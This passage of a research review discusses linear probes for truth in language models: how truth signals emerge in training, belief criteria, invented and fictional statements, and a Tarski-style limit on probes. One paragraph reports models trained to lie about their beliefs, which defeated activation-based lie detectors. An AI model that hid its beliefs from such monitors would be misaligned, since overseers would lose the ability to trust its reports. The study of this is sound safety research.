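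A probe for the truth of the first pair had an AUROC of 0.91 at the second subject, where the model has to predict the second attribute. At the end of the first pair, where most researchers would look for the signal, the AUROC was only 0.57. This model represents truth where a prediction depends on it, which may be after the end of the statement.

Small transformers trained on English sentences about one relation at a time, such as where people work, also memorised first and separated true from false later. The evidence from a large model is less clear. Ravfogel and colleagues tested versions of Pythia-6.9B saved at different points in training, using groups of four statements in which the earlier ones were either all true or all false.

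| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Extra uncertainty after false context (entropy) | AUROC for the truth of the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.01 | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| 20,000 | 66% | 0.36 | 0.75 |
| 80,000 | 82% | 0.42 | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.52 | 0.83 |

All three measures rise together from step 3,000, so there is no clear stage at which the model has memorised facts but lacks a truth signal. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest this is because a real model's training data keeps introducing new facts. They also found no evidence that normalisation creates the signal in Pythia, where it develops gradually over many layers. Their experiments therefore show one way a truth signal can arise, but large models may acquire theirs differently.

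### What this account implies for context and for logical operators

If models learn to represent truth because it helps them predict what comes next, they should be less likely to give correct answers after false statements. Ravfogel and colleagues found this in Llama-3-8B with sentences about the languages people speak. The correct answer was about 4.5 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones. Steering towards "true" in layer 11 made correct answers more probable, even after false sentences.

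This suggests a fifth alternative to truth, the reliability of the text as a whole. In the artificial texts, the two pairs are always both true or both false, so a statement is true exactly when its text is reliable. A text such as "Madrid is in Peru. Oslo is in Chad. Paris is in France." would distinguish the two. A direction for the truth of each statement should give the last sentence a high score, while a direction for reliability should give it a lower score than it would get alone. The account also equates truth with whatever the training text most often pairs with a subject, so it predicts that a popular misconception would score as true.

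The account explains little about logical operators, because the artificial texts contain none. The mechanism compares the attribute the model recalls with the one it reads. The recalled "France" doesn't match "Italy" in either "Paris is in Italy" or "Paris is not in Italy", so a signal for mismatch alone would mark both sentences as false. The early-layer probes behaved this way when they reversed on negated statements. Such a mechanism may therefore explain the direction for the truth of the embedded claim, t_P, better than it explains the general direction, t_G.

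The incentive extends to whole sentences. If true negated statements also tend to occur among true statements, a model would predict better by working out the truth of the whole sentence. But it would have to combine the match with "not", which cancelling and normalising don't do. For "and" and "or", the simplest extension of the mechanism would produce more leftover entries when two parts are false than when one is. The signal would then depend on the number of false parts and not on the operator, much like the additive probe's output. These extensions are speculative, and Ravfogel and colleagues note that their data leave out logical relations, among other things.

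### Four conditions for a belief-like representation

Many things other than belief can pass any single test, so Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions that a representation should meet together. A representation can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree. For each condition, the last column gives something other than belief that could meet it.

| Condition | What it requires | What else could pass |
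|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Scores are mostly right about facts the model should know | Acceptance by the scientific community |
| Coherence | Scores follow the rules of logic and don't change when a sentence is reworded | Truth in a consistent story |
| Uniformity | The same way of reading the activations works for every subject | Plausibility, if the probe can read it on every subject |
| Use | The model relies on the representation as it would rely on a belief | A direction that makes the word "TRUE" more likely |

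The fourth condition requires a change in the model's choices, not only in its true-or-false labels. In Herrmann and Levinstein's example, a model has to recommend an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple to someone going out in the rain. If researchers push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, it should recommend the newspaper. Such tests are generally hard to design because the effect of a belief depends on the model's aims, and a model that is trying to deceive someone also does better with accurate beliefs.

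Coherence is the condition that bears most directly on embedded sentences. Herrmann and Levinstein require that a method that works for "Paris is in France" and for "Proust was a French author" also works when "and" joins them. The scores should obey the laws of probability as well, including

p(not A) = 1 − p(A)

p(A and B) + p(A or B) = p(A) + p(B)

p(A and B) ≤ the smaller of p(A) and p(B)

Suppose that A scores 0.9 and B scores 0.3. If "A and B" scores 0.25, then "A or B" should score 0.95. These checks need no truth labels and don't assume that A and B are independent. All three are needed, because a probe that gave every compound the average of its parts, whatever the operator, would score both compounds 0.6. That satisfies the second law, since the two scores still add up to 1.2, but it breaks the third, since "A and B" scores higher than B. Most of the transfer results for "and" and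 "or" are AUROCs, which can't show whether the scores are coherent in this way.

In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested all four conditions with linear probes on whole activations and on single attention heads. Large models did well on accuracy, and steering along the probes' directions reliably changed their behaviour. Training on varied data made the directions consistent across subjects. Coherence, measured with calibrated probes and by testing probes across data sets, was only moderate. The results were especially encouraging for single heads. They conclude that models can have beliefs on some philosophical accounts, such as minimal functionalism, which defines a belief by the role it plays.

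The earlier objection to joint training also applies to the uniformity result, since a probe trained on many subjects may simply add up a separate direction for each. The moderate coherence is harder to interpret. Models may represent truth imperfectly, as people do, or the probes may track another property that usually agrees with truth but follows different rules when sentences are combined.

Testing a lie detector requires knowing what the model believes, because a false statement is a lie only if the model believes otherwise. In *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained 13 models to deny beliefs that their written reasoning revealed. The median balanced accuracy of detectors based on activations or output probabilities fell from 0.81–0.85 on prompted lies to 0.50–0.65 on these models, where 0.5 is chance.

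### Statements that are neither true nor false

A probe with two possible answers has to classify every statement as true or false, even if the model has no information about it. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* tests such statements using invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." Its data cover cities, medicines and word meanings, and it uses 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters.

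Three kinds of true-or-false probe could withhold an answer when uncertain, but they still often confidently classified the invented statements as true or false. Probes trained to recognise "neither" as a third class did much better, so the activations contain a signal that distinguishes these statements. That signal may reflect unfamiliar names rather than the absence of a truth value.

The paper also concludes that models don't represent truth and falsehood as opposites. One probe was trained to separate true statements from all others, and another to separate false statements from all others. According to the paper, the cosine between the two probes' directions would be near −1 if truth and falsehood were opposites, but the directions were less opposed than that.

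This conclusion doesn't follow, because the third class affects both directions. Suppose that true statements produce the activation (1, 0), false ones (−1, 0) and invented ones (0, 3), with equal numbers of each. The average true activation minus the average of the rest is (1.5, −1.5), and the same calculation for false statements gives (−1.5, −1.5). The cosine between these directions is 0, even though the true and false activations are exact opposites. The paper's cosines are therefore good evidence of a third signal but not of an asymmetry between truth and falsehood.

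In *Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) added statements from well-known fiction to the same data, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean." In all three subject areas, the activations for invented statements were close to those for factual ones, while those for fictional statements were further away. The models therefore seem to distinguish well-known fiction from fact more sharply than invented statements in a factual style from fact.

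Dies and colleagues then retrained their probe with either the invented or the fictional statements labelled as true. They counted the true statements that the original probe classified as true and the new one did not. They also asked the models directly, with and without 100 of the invented or fictional statements in the prompt. The table gives the change as a percentage of all true test statements.

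| Subject | Probe, invented | Probe, fictional | Prompt, invented | Prompt, fictional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 2.1 | 0.4 | 36.3 | 26.1 |
| Medicines | 4.5 | 0.6 | 27.1 | 24.6 |
| Word meanings | 32.7 | 4.1 | 21.4 | 18.4 |

The invented statements caused more rejections than the fictional ones in every comparison. For word meanings, the retrained probe rejected nearly half of the true statements that the original had accepted. Only the probe changed in the probe experiment, so the result is better evidence that true and invented statements overlap in the activations than that models retract beliefs, as Dies and colleagues describe it. A direction that relied on this overlap would partly track whether a sentence sounds factual. The models' answers did change in the prompting experiment, though adding 100 sentences of any kind may have caused some of that change.

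### Whether any probe could capture truth for every sentence

Jansma (2026), in *Truth is not a direction*, argues that a perfect truth probe is impossible. The argument draws on a theorem by the logician Alfred Tarski, according to which a sufficiently expressive language can't define truth for all of its own sentences. Jansma applies it to this sentence:

"The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE."

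The probe is wrong about the sentence "The probe scores this sentence as FALSE" whichever score it gives. If it scores the sentence as true, the sentence is false, and if it scores the sentence as false, the sentence is true.

The argument assumes that the probe can be described in English. This is reasonable because the description would only have to specify the model, layer, weights and cut-off. The argument holds even if the model doesn't understand the description, because the probe is wrong whichever score it gives.

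A second assumption is that the probe must label every sentence "true" or "false". If it could leave this sentence unlabeled, it would avoid the error, but the sentence would then be false because its score wouldn't be FALSE, and the probe would have missed a false sentence. Leaving sentences unlabeled can therefore prevent wrong labels without making it possible to label every sentence correctly.

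Jansma also considers scores between 0 and 1. "This sentence is not true" could consistently score 0.5, because its score x would have to equal 1 − x. But "This sentence has a truth score below 0.5" has no consistent score. Any score below 0.5 would make it completely true, so it should score 1, and any other score would make it false, so it should score 0.

The argument is sound, but it shows only that no probe can classify every sentence correctly. It doesn't depend on directions or activations, and would apply equally to a panel of experts if the sentence described their verdicts. It also creates no lasting paradox, because the probe is a fixed calculation. Once the probe has produced a score, the sentence is either true or false, and the probe has misclassified it.

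Jansma tried the attack on Qwen3.5-4B with a probe trained on 120 sentences. The probe classified 94% of 36 ordinary test sentences correctly. It gave an accurate score to "This sentence is written in English", but its scores for sentences like the one above varied widely. Jansma presents this only as an illustration, and the argument holds whatever the scores are. The variation may only mean that these sentences differ from the training data.

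This argument doesn't affect the narrower claim that a direction tracks the truth of ordinary factual statements. "Paris is in France" doesn't mention a probe, nor does its negation or any combination of it with other facts about cities. A table of cities and countries, with the rules for "not", "and" and "or", would classify all of these sentences correctly. Tarski showed how to define truth for a restricted language in this way, working from outside the language and building up from its simplest sentences. Logic therefore doesn't prevent a model from computing the truth of such sentences or a probe from reading the result.
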